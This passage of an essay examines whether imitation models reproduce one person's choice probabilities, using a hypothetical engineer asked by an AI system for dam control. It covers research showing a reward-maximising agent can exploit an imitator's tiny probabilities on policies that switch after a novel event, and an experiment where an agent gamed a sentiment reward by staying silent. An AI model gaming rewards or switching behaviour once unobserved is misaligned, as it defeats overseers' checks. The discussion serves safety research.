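Ana may be like the wheel in some respects. If tiny differences in her brain determine whether she refuses, and about three tenths of the possibilities in every small range lead to refusal, then almost any smooth measure gives a probability of refusal of about 0.3. But in the alarm example, one threshold separates all the refusals from all the questions, so the probability depends heavily on how we weight the two sides.

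List bases his own answer on the special sciences, such as psychology, which describe the world more coarsely than physics does. A psychologist might describe Ana as tired, well informed and worried about the village. Many physical states fit that description, and some lead to a refusal while others lead to a question. Her probability of refusing, given the description, can then be 0.3 even if the physics is deterministic. Where people observe the same kind of situation repeatedly, they can test the choice of measure against the frequencies of her replies. If reading times predict her refusals of contractors better than reading speeds do, that is a reason to use times. For a request she has never received, the employer has to assume that the same measure still applies.

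### Keeping several distributions

An employer who can't justify one weight could keep a set of distributions. Suppose every weight from 0.4 to 0.8 on "briefed" seems acceptable. Then Ana's probability of approving lies between 0.06 and 0.10, of asking between 0.44 and 0.60, and of refusing between 0.30 and 0.50. The employer can assert whatever is true of every distribution in the set, much as supervaluationists assert what is true on every acceptable selection function. For example, Ana is more likely to ask for more information than to approve, but there is no answer to whether she is more likely to refuse than to ask.

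Often that is enough. Suppose the employer won't use any stand-in that has more than a 0.15 probability of handing over the gates. Even if we allow every weight from 0 to 1, that probability is at most 0.12 for Ana's imitator, so it passes and nobody has to choose a weight.

A set doesn't tell the imitator how to draw a reply, though. It could pass the decision to a person whenever the set is too wide, but on the night of the flood nobody can reach Ana. Alternatively, the designers could pick a compromise. One way to measure how far apart two distributions are is to add up the differences between their probabilities and divide by two. For the weights of 0.8 and 0.4, this gives

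$$\frac{0.04 + 0.16 + 0.20}{2} = 0.20.$$

A weight of 0.6 gives probabilities of 0.08 for approving, 0.52 for asking and 0.40 for refusing. This weight is 0.10 from each end of the range, so no other weight has a smaller worst-case error. That makes it a sensible compromise, but no evidence about Ana supports it over the other weights in the range.

Disagreement about the weight can still do less damage here than it would with a point target. Suppose one imitator uses a weight of 0.8 and another uses 0.4. If both always send Ana's likeliest reply, the first always asks for more information and the second always refuses. If they instead sample using the same random number, with the intervals in the same order as before (approve, refuse, ask), they send the same reply 80% of the time. A small change in the weight always makes a small change to the distribution, but it can change which reply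 is likeliest.

This advantage depends on how much Ana's behaviour varies within each situation. If she always asked when briefed and always refused when unbriefed, each situation's distribution would put all its probability on a different reply. An imitator given the wrong situation would then reply wrongly every time, whether or not it sampled.

How much the choice of distribution matters also depends on the stakes. If the harm from each possible reply is scored from 0 to 100, two distributions that are 0.20 apart can differ in expected harm by at most 20. That may be tolerable for ordinary requests. But suppose that wrongly handing over the gates could flood a village. In 1,000 such requests, an imitator of the unbriefed Ana would approve about 20 and an imitator of the briefed Ana about 120, so a gap of 0.10 in the probability of approval would mean about 100 more handovers.

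### Probabilities over distributions

The designers might try to avoid choosing by giving probabilities to the weights themselves. If they give 0.5 to each of 0.8 and 0.4, the average weight is 0.6, and they get the compromise distribution again. Someone can then ask why they chose 0.5. If a colleague prefers to give 0.9 to the higher weight and 0.1 to the lower, the average becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76.$$

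They could give probabilities to these two opinions as well, and so on.

This doesn't create an endless calculation. If they stop after any finite number of levels, the levels collapse into one distribution, because

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_i P(i)\,p_i(a \mid s),$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$th candidate and $P(i)$ its probability. Giving 0.5 to each of the two opinions, for instance, produces an average weight of 0.68. An imitator that first draws a candidate and then draws a reply from it will send each reply as often as one that draws from the average directly.

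But the collapse doesn't justify the result. If the designers allow any probabilities for the weights 0.4 and 0.8, the average can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, which is the range they started with. Adding another level narrows the range only if they have a reason to prefer certain probabilities at that level.

Averaging makes sense when 0.6 is a credence about whether someone briefed Ana, or the chance of a briefing at the start of a shift. In both cases there is no need to ask about further levels, because the weight concerns something outside the calculation. If there is no fact about which colleague would have done the handover, a credence of 0.6 isn't about anything. The designers can still use 0.6, but the resulting 40% chance of a refusal depends on their choice as well as on Ana.

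## Whether a trained model's probabilities are the person's own

Even if the designers have decided which Ana they mean and what situation she is in, and she has a definite probability of doing each thing she might do there, the imitator still has to get those probabilities right. It samples from its predictive distribution, which depends on how much the model knows about Ana as well as on how much her behavior varies.

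### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

Suppose Ana can only approve or refuse a certain kind of request. One model has learned that she refuses half of these requests, more or less at random. Another has learned that she always gives the same answer, but not which one, so it considers it equally likely that she always refuses and that she never does. Both models predict a refusal with a probability of 0.5, just as Ben and Carla gave the same number for different reasons.

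The difference matters once the imitator samples. Samples from the first model look like Ana's own replies. If she in fact always refuses, half of the samples from the second model are still approvals.

Ana's next reply can't tell the employer which kind of 0.5 it has, because both models gave that reply the same probability and so have the same log loss. Two independent replies to the same request can. If she refuses at random half the time, the probability of two refusals is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If she always does the same thing, it is

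$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

Two refusals therefore double the odds that her reply is fixed, while one refusal and one approval rule it out.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They point out that a model can be well calibrated and still predict individual cases poorly. Calibration means, for example, that the event happens in half the cases where the model predicts 0.5. Suppose 200 of Ana's requests come from contractors, whom she always refuses, and 200 from inspectors, whom she never refuses. A model that ignores the sender and predicts 0.5 for all 400 is perfectly calibrated, but each prediction is off by 0.5. An employer who checked only the model's average refusal rate would miss these errors.

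Their remedy is to train the model on pairs of independent replies and let it see one reply while it predicts the other. They call this cheating. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from looking. Let $q(a)$ be the probability the model gives to reply $a$, and $q(a \mid a)$ the probability it gives to $a$ after seeing that the other reply was $a$. Then

$$V(a) = q(a)\,\big(q(a \mid a) - q(a)\big)$$

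estimates the variance of the true probability around $q(a)$. For the model that knows Ana refuses at random, this is $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. For the model that doesn't know which way she always goes, it is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$, a standard deviation of 0.5. That is correct, since her true probability is either 0 or 1. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, the estimate is right on average over the cases the model can't tell apart.

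The method needs two independent replies to the same input, and the suggested way to get them is to ask two different experts. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) similarly needs several independent labels per case, and names this as its main limitation. Crowds of people labelling pictures can supply them. Getting independent replies from Ana alone is harder, because she remembers what she said before. If she refuses a request on Monday and sees it again on Thursday, she may refuse again just to be consistent. Her replies would then always match, and the formula would give 0.25 even if Monday's refusal was as random as a coin toss.

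The employer could reword the request so that she doesn't recognise it, since remembering it would make her look more fixed than she is, but the new wording may affect her reply. Waiting until she has forgotten the request gives her time to change her mind, which would make her look more variable than she is. For a request she has never received, there are no replies to observe.

### Replies that the record can't rule out

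A model that doesn't know Ana well has to give some probability to things she would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies the consequences for a Bayesian imitator. This imitator starts with a credence in each of many candidate policies, updates these credences on the person's recorded actions, and predicts the next action by averaging over the candidates.

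For any candidate that fits Ana's logs well, there is another that behaves identically until an AI system first asks for control of the gates, then approves everything. No such request appears in the logs, so the two candidates predicted every recorded reply equally well, and the record can't change their relative credences, however long it is. Any difference between their credences comes from the imitator's starting assumptions.

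Cohen and colleagues consider an imitator that starts out preferring simple policies, and halves a candidate's credence for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. If describing the switch to approving everything takes 20 extra bits, the switching candidate keeps

$$2^{-20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of the credence of the ordinary one. An imitator that samples would hardly ever act on it. But there are many possible switches, and a less careful model might give much more probability to replies that Ana would never send.

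Suppose she would never approve a certain kind of request, but the model gives approval a probability of 0.01. Over 300 independent draws, the probability of at least one approval is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Copies of the imitator at thirty dams would make 300 draws in total after ten requests each. The employer could forbid every reply with a probability of 0.01 or less, but some of those are replies Ana really does give one time in a hundred. The employer can't tell from the probability alone which replies come from Ana and which come from the model's ignorance.

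### Optimising near an imitator

Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with a system that does more than sample. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward rarely captures everything its designers want, so developers of language models usually penalise the agent for straying too far from a model that only predicts human text. They measure the distance by the KL divergence from the agent to the predictor.

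This is the wrong way round for a model trained on log loss, which barely penalises an imitator for giving a small probability to things the person never does. If Ana would never send her password but the imitator gives sending it a tiny probability, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from Ana.

They prove that once something happens that has never happened before in the agent's history, there is a policy that earns almost the highest reward possible, according to the imitator's predictions, and whose total divergence from the imitator is limited. The limit depends on the lengths of three programs: one that computes the reward, one that recognises the new event, and one that computes a number combining the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. It also includes a constant for the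 code that searches for the policy.

The proof uses the fact that every candidate in the imitator's set has a switching version, which behaves the same way until the new event and then follows the reward-seeking policy. If specifying the switch takes 20 bits, the imitator already assigns about a millionth of its credence to that behaviour. The agent uses up about 20 bits of divergence once and can then follow the policy for as long as it likes. This holds even though the people in the training data would never behave that way.

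More data barely helps. As the record grows, there are fewer simple events that have never happened, so the simplest one left takes a longer program to recognise. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this program, the event's complexity, grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

One experiment tested part of this with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that only predicts text. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was the score an automatic classifier gave the student's answers for how positive they were. Mixtral was also the predictor the agent had to stay close to. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent could diverge from it by a total of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

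The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty answer as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 20 nats of divergence, the agent also removed the blank lines between turns, which made room for more rewards. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and chose Mixtral's own teaching over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

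A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to a student. If they are right, Mixtral assigns this behaviour a higher probability than its frequency in real conversations.

The experiment is small, with seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. It also doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is a simple policy for reasons other than maximising reward. The theorem is about an idealised reasoner that no real computer could run. The researchers also say that such behaviour is fairly unlikely when one samples from the imitator directly.

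The result is therefore a warning for an employer who wants more than imitation. If Ana's employer only samples from the model, errors appear about as often as the model's probabilities imply. If it also trains the imitator to clear requests quickly, the training can make whichever of those errors clears the queue fastest more common.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

The imitator that Cohen and Hutter designed with Neel Nanda, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treats the two kinds of 0.5 differently. It also assigns credences to many candidate policies. It ranks them by credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least $\alpha$ times the total credence of that policy and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designers choose. For each action, it then uses the *lowest* probability that any of the kept policies gives, rather than an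 average. It consults the person with the remaining probability.

Suppose it keeps two candidates for Ana's replies to the AI system:

| Reply | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Imitator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refuse | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ask for more information | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, so the imitator consults Ana the remaining 20% of the time and uses her reply. If Candidate 1 is correct, refusals make up $0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.36$ of the replies, slightly more than her true 0.30. But the imitator never sends any particular reply on its own more often than she would.

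In the earlier example, she can only approve or refuse each request. If every candidate has her refusing at random half the time, the lowest probability for each reply is 0.5, and the imitator never consults her. If the candidates are "always refuses" and "never refuses", the lowest probability for each reply is 0, and it consults her every time. It can distinguish these cases without having seen two replies to the same request, because it uses each candidate's probabilities separately instead of only their average.

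The imitator also tends to consult her when something new happens. If $\alpha$ is small enough that the candidate that suddenly approves everything stays on the list, the imitator can't act alone on any reply that this candidate rules out.

The safety guarantee depends on whether Ana's true policy stays on the list. If it had a credence of $w$ at the start, it stays there forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. With $w$ at one in a million and $\alpha$ at one in a hundred million, that is 99%. Cohen and Hutter also limit how often the imitator consults the person. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of consulting at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

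$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so consultations must become rarer in the long run. But with three replies and the numbers above, the limit is about $7 \times 10^{31}$, so the imitator could consult Ana on every request that any dam will ever receive.

It did far better in a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by making random choices about four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considered about half a million candidate policies. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which included a request. Across 20 runs, the imitator consulted the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. After 1,000 steps, the candidates on its list gave one particular recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator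 used the lowest, 0.11.

Cohen and Hutter name two main weaknesses. The method assumes that Ana's true policy is among the candidates, which they admit is often unrealistic, and the designers need a good value for $\alpha$, which means estimating the credence her policy had at the start. The first assumption also presupposes that she *has* a policy, with an exact probability for every reply in every situation. If there is no fact about which colleague would have briefed her, no candidate is the true one for that request.

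Their result that bad events stay unlikely if they would have been unlikely with Ana in charge requires a further assumption. Ana and everyone else must respond to an action in the same way whether she or the imitator chose it. The limit also tightens slowly, so if an event were a thousand times less likely under Ana, the limit on its probability under the imitator would fall by less than a factor of a thousand.

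Cohen and colleagues prove that this imitator would solve the problem they found with the ordinary Bayesian one. If Ana's policy is on the list, the imitator's probabilities never exceed hers, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to her. They couldn't test this because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. Training several models and comparing them may be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

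The flood case has a more basic problem, because the imitator has to consult Ana and nobody can reach her. The imitator could decline to reply, but whether that is safe depends on what happens to the gates in the meantime.

### How well models predict individuals

Researchers have now tested language models against thousands of real people. They often divide a model's accuracy by how consistently the people repeat their own answers when retested, a correction that Park and colleagues made well known in 2024. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), Park and colleagues' original agents scored about 85% with this correction, while agents given only demographic facts scored about 70%.

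The correction is reasonable, but it doesn't measure whether the model has the person's probabilities. With Ana's probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, sampling matches her only 46% of the time. Her own independent replies match each other just as rarely, so a perfect imitator that samples has a corrected score of 100%. One that always asks for more information scores

$$\frac{0.60}{0.46} \approx 130\%.$$

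Like a plain count of matches, the corrected score favours a point target.

A retest also can't show which people are variable, which matters when imitating one particular person. Suppose people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question on a retest 80% of the time. Everyone might give their preferred answer with a probability of about 0.89, or 60% of people might never change their answer while the other 40% pick at random each time, which gives $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

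In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) held back 17 tasks, mostly well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and had language-model twins of 2,058 people predict those people's answers. The twins had not seen the answers, but the model's training data may well have included descriptions of the experiments.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test by inviting the same people back for 19 further studies, which included new designs and materials and covered topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers compared 164 outcomes. Of the large tests of individual twins, this one comes closest to testing what a person would do in a new situation.

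The most recent figures come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a rewritten version of Park's work that now uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. For each of 1,052 Americans, the model received a two-hour interview, survey answers, or both. It then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and their choices in five economic games played for real money. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped heavily with the input.

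| Test | Random guess | No data about the individual | Rich data about the individual | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins, classic experiments | 0.592 | – | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| Twins, new studies | 0.629 | 0.734 | 0.748 | – |
| Simulations, survey answers | 0.35 | 0.593 | 0.728 | 0.795 |
| Simulations, economic games (average error) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The rows use different measures. The survey row counts exact matches. The two rows for twins give partial credit for near misses on numerical scales, which is why random guessing does so well. Lower numbers are better in the last row. The predictions in the column for no individual data come from a language model without personal details for the new studies, the sample's most common answer for the survey, and the sample average for the games.

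On the survey, knowing about the person helps a good deal. Dividing by retest consistency gives the simulations 92%, but it also gives 75% to a rule that predicts the most common answer for everybody. A fairer comparison is how far they get from that rule towards the retest, which is

$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 67\%.$$

Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same questions, and it did better, with an accuracy of 75.2%. That method can't be used for a request that nobody has answered.

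In the new studies, personal data hardly improved accuracy. Twins given more than 500 of a person's answers were only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and not significantly more accurate than one given 14 demographic facts. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone, so the extra answers do carry a little information about how people differ.

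The two teams' results don't establish that imitation works for old questions and fails for new ones, because Peng and colleagues used older language models than Park's team did, and different information about each person. Park's team checked one of Peng's complaints, that twins resemble a generic model more than the people they imitate. This was true of simulations built from demographics, which agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61%. But simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64%.

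The kind of question also seems to matter. Interviews and surveys improved predictions of what people said about politics, religion and family, but not of what they did in economic games with money at stake. In those games, no simulation that relied on prompts beat predicting the sample average for everyone. The trained models reduced the error to 0.24 or 0.25, but they did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. Deciding whether to hand over the gates is more like a choice in a game than an opinion in a survey, so I wouldn't expect an imitator to predict it as well as the survey figures suggest, though nobody has tested this.

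### Variation across people and within one person

All these scores compare one prediction with one answer. Other studies compare whole distributions, but usually of answers across many people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives an example in which 49 of 100 respondents answered "magazines", 43 "newspapers" and 4 "road signs". A model that gives "newspapers" a probability of 0.43 matches the group. This doesn't show that any one respondent would say "newspapers" 43% of the time, because most of them may give the same answer every time they are asked.

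The same is true of engineers. If 30 out of 100 would refuse the AI system's request, perhaps each has a 0.3 chance of refusing, or perhaps 30 of them always refuse and the other 70 never do. A model with data only on the group should predict 0.3 for Ana either way. That number again reflects ignorance about Ana, because it uses differences between people in place of variation in her own choices.

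Even across groups, the match is imperfect. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' answers with people's on a range of cognitive tasks. On text tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average distance of 0.10 from the human distributions, compared with 0.28 for a random baseline and 0.05 for a human reference. On tasks with images, its distance was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random and 0.07 for the human reference. So it closed more than three quarters of the gap between the random baseline and the human reference on text, and about half on images. It did worse at predicting average answers to the text tasks, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of 0.55, compared with 0.93 for the human reference.

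Twins can also agree with one another far more than people do. When Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of the participants refused it, both the first time and on the retest, but only 4% of their twins did. In another experiment, the participants split between two lotteries, while every twin chose the safer one.

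There are two possible explanations, which would need different fixes. The twins' probabilities may be wrong, or they may be roughly right but each twin gives its most likely answer instead of sampling. If everyone had a 0.45 chance of refusing the vaccine, twins that always gave the most likely answer would never refuse. Toubia and colleagues tried a version with more randomness in how the model picks its words, and its accuracy was almost the same, 71.2% instead of 71.7%. But accuracy is a poor guide here, because giving the most likely answer tends to raise it.

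The results of Park and colleagues allow a more direct look at variation within one person. They correct the correlation between simulated and real answers for the fact that neither is perfectly repeatable, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two repeat correlations. For survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation was 0.64 before the correction and 0.74 after it, and the participants' own retest correlation was 0.76. If $r$ is the simulations' correlation with themselves from one run to the next, then

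$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{0.76 \times r}} = 0.74,$$

which gives an $r$ of about 0.98. This is only approximate, because the published figures are rounded averages. But it suggests that the simulations hardly varied at all, while the people they represented did.

That doesn't prove that people's answers are a matter of chance, since some people will have changed their minds between sessions. A simulation of Ana as she was on one day arguably shouldn't reproduce later changes. Still, an employer who runs such a simulation several times and gets the same reply each time shouldn't take this as evidence that Ana would always give that reply.

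### Getting from the record to new questions

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build a model that would carry over to new tasks, which they present in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychological experiments. They take the match between the model's behaviour and people's as a sign that it works somewhat as human cognition does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts people's choices remarkably well on the benchmark its makers introduced, but raises theoretical concerns about the model.

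That inference matters when a situation is unprecedented. If a model made the same predictions as Ana's mind because it worked in a similar way, we would have some reason to trust it about a request she never received. A good score on recorded choices is weaker evidence, because the candidate that imitates Ana only until the first request from an AI system would get the same score.

Another approach is to correct the model's errors, which is possible even for a question that has no human answers. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) adjusts digital twins' answers to such a question based on how twins and people compare on other questions. The study covers 13 ways of describing people to the model, three language models and three datasets, and the best of its methods improved on the unadjusted twins in every combination.

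It works only for structured answers, such as ratings and multiple choice, and only if the twins' answers already contain some information about the people. Ana's three replies would fit the format. But the employer would also have to assume that the model's errors about the AI system's request are much like its errors about contractors' requests, and it has no replies from her that could test this assumption. *SYN-DIGITS* recommends that consequential decisions still be based on human data.

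## Whether separate samples add up to one person

Suppose the imitator has exactly the right probability for each reply Ana might give to each request. Those probabilities still don't determine how her replies to different requests are correlated.

### Two requests, each refused with probability 0.3

On the night of the flood, the AI system might have asked for control of the power grid instead of the dam. Suppose Ana would refuse either request with probability 0.3. Here are three ways she might be:

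| What Ana is like | Probability that she would refuse either request | Probability that she would have refused the grid request, given that she refused the dam request |
|---|---|---|
| On 30% of nights she distrusts machines and would refuse both | 0.3 | 1 |
| She decides each request independently | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| On 30% of nights she worries about the dam, on another 30% about the grid, and she refuses only the request she is worried about | 0 | 0 |

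A colleague who watched her for a thousand nights, with one request each night, couldn't tell these cases apart, because in each one she refuses about 30% of the dam requests and about 30% of the grid requests.

In general, if she refuses one request with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, then

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{refuses both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

The upper bound holds because refusing both can't be more likely than refusing one. The lower bound holds because two refusals whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. For Ana the range is 0 to 0.3. Dividing by 0.3, the probability that she refuses the dam request, gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that she refuses the grid request given that she refused the dam request. We therefore can't infer anything definite about the second refusal from the first. The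 range is narrow only for replies that are nearly certain. If she refused each request with probability 0.95, she would refuse both with probability at least 0.90.

If both requests arrive on the same night, an imitator whose policy takes account of everything that has happened so far, like Cohen and Hutter's, can learn from her records how her second reply depends on her first. But this doesn't show how her replies to *alternative* requests are related. She might refuse the grid request to be consistent with having refused the dam request, a reason she wouldn't have had if the grid request had come alone.

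### Noise, and a query in three steps

Computer scientists usually answer such questions with a structural causal model. It writes each variable as a fixed function of its causes and some random "noise", which stands for everything the model leaves out. For Ana's reply this is

$$a = f(s, U),$$

where $s$ is the request and $U$ is the noise. Once $U$ has a value, each request leads to exactly one reply. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, follow Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, in answering a counterfactual question in three steps:

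1. Use what actually happened to work out which values of the noise are possible, and how likely each is.
2. Change the situation and leave the noise alone.
3. Recompute the outcome.

The sampling method from the start of Ana's story has this form, with the random number as $U$. The imitator approves the dam request if $U$ is below 0.1, refuses it if $U$ is between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise asks. Suppose the probabilities for the grid request are 0.4 for approving, 0.3 for refusing and 0.3 for asking. With the outcomes in the same order, the imitator approves the grid request if $U$ is below 0.4, refuses it if $U$ is between 0.4 and 0.7, and otherwise asks.

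Now suppose it refused the dam request. Step one then puts $U$ between 0.1 and 0.4. Step two swaps in the grid request, and step three gives an approval for every $U$ in that range, so it would certainly have approved.

But putting "approve" first was an arbitrary choice. If the order is refuse, approve, ask, the imitator refuses either request whenever $U$ is below 0.3. So if it refused the dam request, it would certainly have refused the grid request too. Reordering the replies has changed this conditional probability from 0 to 1, without changing the probability of any reply to either request.

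Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four outcomes and conclude that no data could distinguish the two orderings. They also object that, in one ordering, the outcome switches to an alternative that the change of situation made *less* likely, although the original outcome was as likely as before. To exclude this, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome can switch to an alternative only if the change multiplies the alternative's probability by more than it multiplies the probability of the original outcome. For Ana, the probability of asking for more information falls from 0.6 to 0.3 between the dam and the grid, while the probability of refusing stays the same. So if Ana refused the dam request, stability rules out that she would have asked for more information about the grid. It still allows that she would have approved the grid request, because approval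 becomes four times as likely.

### Gumbel noise

Oberst and Sontag's own model satisfies this condition. It gives every possible reply a separate noise term $G_a$, adds it to the logarithm of the reply's probability, and sends the reply with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big(\log p(a \mid s) + G_a\big).$$

The noise terms come from the Gumbel distribution. To draw one, we take a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and compute $-\log(-\log u)$. With this noise, each reply is chosen with exactly its assigned probability, which is why statisticians had long used the "Gumbel-max trick" for sampling. The new step was to keep the same noise when the situation changes.

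For Ana, a refusal wins under both requests only if its noise is large enough to beat each rival under whichever request favours that rival more. Approval is a third as likely as refusal for the dam and 4/3 as likely for the grid. Asking is twice as likely as refusal for the dam and equally likely for the grid. Taking the larger ratio for each rival gives

$$P(\text{refuses both}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{4}{3} + 2} = \frac{3}{13} \approx 0.23.$$

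Given that she refused the dam request, she would therefore have refused the grid request with probability $0.23/0.3 \approx 0.77$, and otherwise approved it.

Oberst and Sontag used the model to inspect treatment policies for sepsis in a simulator. They learned a new policy from the records of 1,000 simulated patients. Standard methods rated it above the policy used to treat those patients, though it was actually much worse. They then replayed individual patients under the new policy, using the noise inferred from what had happened. About 10% of them had died but would most likely have lived, according to the model. In one such case, the learned model predicted a quick discharge for a patient whose glucose was dangerously low, because it didn't include glucose levels. The replay helped find this error in the model, but it didn't establish what would have happened to the patient.

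*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason to prefer 0.77 to 0.3 or 1. It notes that later researchers found other noise models that also satisfy stability, but defends Gumbel noise by appealing to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled human choice as picking the option with the highest score plus noise. If the scores are the log probabilities, there are more than two options, and the noise terms are independent draws from one distribution, then only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities.

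Thurstone was modelling people, but that isn't enough to justify using his model for Ana, because the proof concerns one choice at a time. It doesn't show that the noise attached to "refuse" would have been the same for the grid as for the dam. If each request had its own fresh Gumbel noise, her probabilities would be unchanged, and the answer would again be 0.3. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone as mainly an appeal to precedent.

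### Replaying a language model

A language model picks each word by sampling, so the same method can be used to ask what it would have written in other circumstances. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) take a model's story about a Captain Lyra and ask how it would have gone if the model had named her Captain Maeve. They point out that a model can't work this out by itself, because it keeps no internal memory of how it generated earlier words. Their method reuses the Gumbel noise from the original story, which takes almost no extra computation. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, this method produced text closer to the original than sampling with ordered intervals did.

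Ravfogel's team can also start from a finished text whose noise nobody recorded. For each word, their algorithm draws a winning score for the word that appeared, then draws lower scores for all the others. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the result is a random draw from the possible counterfactuals.

They used this to test methods for altering a model in one narrow respect, such as making GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. For each altered model, they took 500 continuations that the original model had written from the opening words of Wikipedia sentences and regenerated them with the inferred noise. A perfectly targeted change would leave nearly all of these the same. The most precise method still changed the text by about 10 to 15%, measured by the edits needed to turn one version into the other.

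They also regenerated 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions put it in Rome. Other details sometimes changed too. In one pair, the original had Bernard le Gendre establishing the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and the counterfactual had Pope Hadrian establishing it in Rome in 1108.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that reusing the noise for each word often preserves the wrong thing. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion in the jungle instead, option 2 would have been to face the lion. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, which would now be reckless, even though its original choice was cautious.

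They solve this by choosing a more abstract feature of the action, such as whether it is courageous. They infer the noise behind that feature, recompute the feature in the new situation, and then draw an action from the model's own probabilities, weighted towards actions with that feature. They prove that averaging over the noise recovers the model's original probabilities. The method therefore changes how the situations are linked but does not change the distribution in each one.

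Two experiments on generated text compared it with word-level noise. One used 250 short biographies and altered GPT2-XL to write about women instead of men. The other changed the last word of the prompt for Reddit comments. The table shows how often the most probable value of the chosen feature changed.

| Test | Feature | Word-level noise | Abstract method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Profession | 40% | 4% |
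| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Emotion | 32% | 2% |
| Reddit comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotion | 37% | 5% |

When another language model chose the features, the abstract method still did better, but the gap was smaller. For the comments by Llama-3.2-1B, the feature changed 41% of the time instead of 67%.

These results confirm that the method preserves the features its users choose, but not that those features *should* stay the same, because there is no true counterfactual biography to compare with. We face the same choice with Ana, whose refusal at the dam fits two descriptions. We could classify it as "keeps control", which suggests that she would also have refused the grid request. Or we could classify it as "avoids delay", since asking for more information takes time while the water rises. In that case she might have approved the grid request, as long as she did so quickly.

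### Bounds instead of a noise model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) computes the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible causal model allows, instead of choosing one noise model. It covers systems where each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a known probability. Without further assumptions, the bounds are those from the formula for Ana's two refusals, divided by the probability of what actually happened.

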